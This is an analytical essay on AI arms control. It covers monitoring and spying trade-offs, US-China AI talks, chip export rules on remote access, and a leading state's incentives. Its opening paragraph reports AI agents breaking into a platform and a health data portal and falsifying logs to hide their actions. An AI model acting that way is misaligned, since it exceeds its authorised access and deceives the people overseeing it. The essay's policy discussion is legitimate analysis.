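Hacking is the clearest example of how a general model can serve as a weapon, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia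 later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both incidents show that such agents can break into real organisations, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended target.

To repeat this deliberately, an attacker would need access to a capable model and enough chips to run many copies at once. A limit on training would help only if it had prevented the model from being built. Otherwise, the developer has to keep the model's parameters secure and watch for misuse, and the owners of vulnerable computers have to fix security flaws before someone finds them.

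### When better monitoring is better spying

Daley argues that technology that detects more and intrudes less can worsen Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and revealing secrets. An AI program that searches data-centre records for a banned run can also use them to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The inspecting side can learn still more by combining the records with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases, and it can keep the records for better programs to analyse later.

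Governments know this, so they will limit what they hand over. The other side will then be less certain that they are complying and will demand more access, which makes the monitored government more worried about spying. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can leave less room for an agreement.

Daley also argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both sides needed inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley says each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year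 did not ban underground tests.

Science could not settle the dispute over inspections. If, to take an invented figure, 100 tremors a year had looked suspicious and inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 3% chance of a visit under the Soviet offer and a 7% chance under the American one. A 7% chance is clearly better, but the calculation doesn't show whether either would have been enough to deter a cheat.

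Opponents of an agreement can exploit such doubts. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same dispute about secret training runs, with opponents treating every imaginable method of evasion as a reason to reject the whole agreement.

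Daley partly accepts each of the three main replies. One is that engineers can try to separate the answer an inspector needs from the secrets around it. For example, cryptographic methods can prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Researchers have reduced leaks of secrets in six narrowly defined tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. Separating out the answer also can't stop intelligence services from combining it with what they already know.

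Joint testing might narrow the technical disputes before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter development and testing cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises where both countries measure what a monitoring system detects and what sensitive information it reveals.

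Governments could also settle for an agreement that only gives warning. This needs less certainty than a cap, because a state that misses one secret training run has not given up its own development and can still respond when it finds out. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, but it gives up any limit on how destructive AI may become. The warning would help only if governments could use it, for example to repair critical systems before a new model became available to attackers.

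### How far governments have gone

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. Their officials held their first formal dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported, citing Chinese radio. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi established a new dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

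The channel was not working when the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents.

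In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI. On his return, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had previously insisted that regulation would help China to win. The talks might next cover uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named both as possible subjects. Neither country wants terrorists to have those capabilities, so these subjects are more promising than the two countries' own systems.

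The strongest existing controls on compute come from the United States alone. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance said export law did not cover renting computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department reversed that guidance with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

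Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together and that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion.

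The limit still allows serious AI development. At the usual efficiency, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. Companies may also challenge the rule, since the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale takes that support to mean that the department thought it needed a new law.

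Export controls can slow the spread of advanced AI to China without China's consent, but they don't limit what American companies build. Scher and Thiergart note that keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to join a later treaty. But the controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that no outsider can monitor. Trump acknowledged this when he said he wanted to sell China only older chips, because if America won't supply them, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, the chip supply will remain a choke point for some time, but a treaty that depends on it would be easier to start now than later.

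China is unlikely to see these controls as a step towards arms control. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that proposals that lock in one country's lead can't be expected to look fair to its rivals.

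### Would a leader accept limits?

The leading country has the least reason to agree to a cap. In November Trump said that the United States was leading, China was second, and "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believed this would refuse to stop before it had won. Daley accepts that even a duty to announce large training runs in advance would be a bad deal for the leading country, since its rival would learn when to speed up.

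A lead in AI is valuable only if it lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Such a narrow gap makes a cap harder to negotiate, because both sides may expect to win. But if both governments came to think that no lead would last, a cap could become easier to negotiate, because neither would give up much by accepting it.

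The leading state might also doubt that it would benefit from winning. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose strategy Hatz reviews, suggest that rivals could deter a bid for dominance by threatening to attack the data centres behind it. The leading state could also lose control of the system it is building. In the earlier example, a state that valued an open race at 15 refused an agreement worth 10. If it believed there was a 40% chance that sabotage or loss of control would leave it with nothing, the race would be worth only 9, and it would prefer the agreement. It would still have to trust the inspections, and a threat to bomb data centres might start a war.

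Statements from Washington don't suggest that the government sees the odds this way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two views are compatible because the leading country can agree to a channel for reporting accidents without giving up the lead it is counting on, which it would lose under a cap on training.
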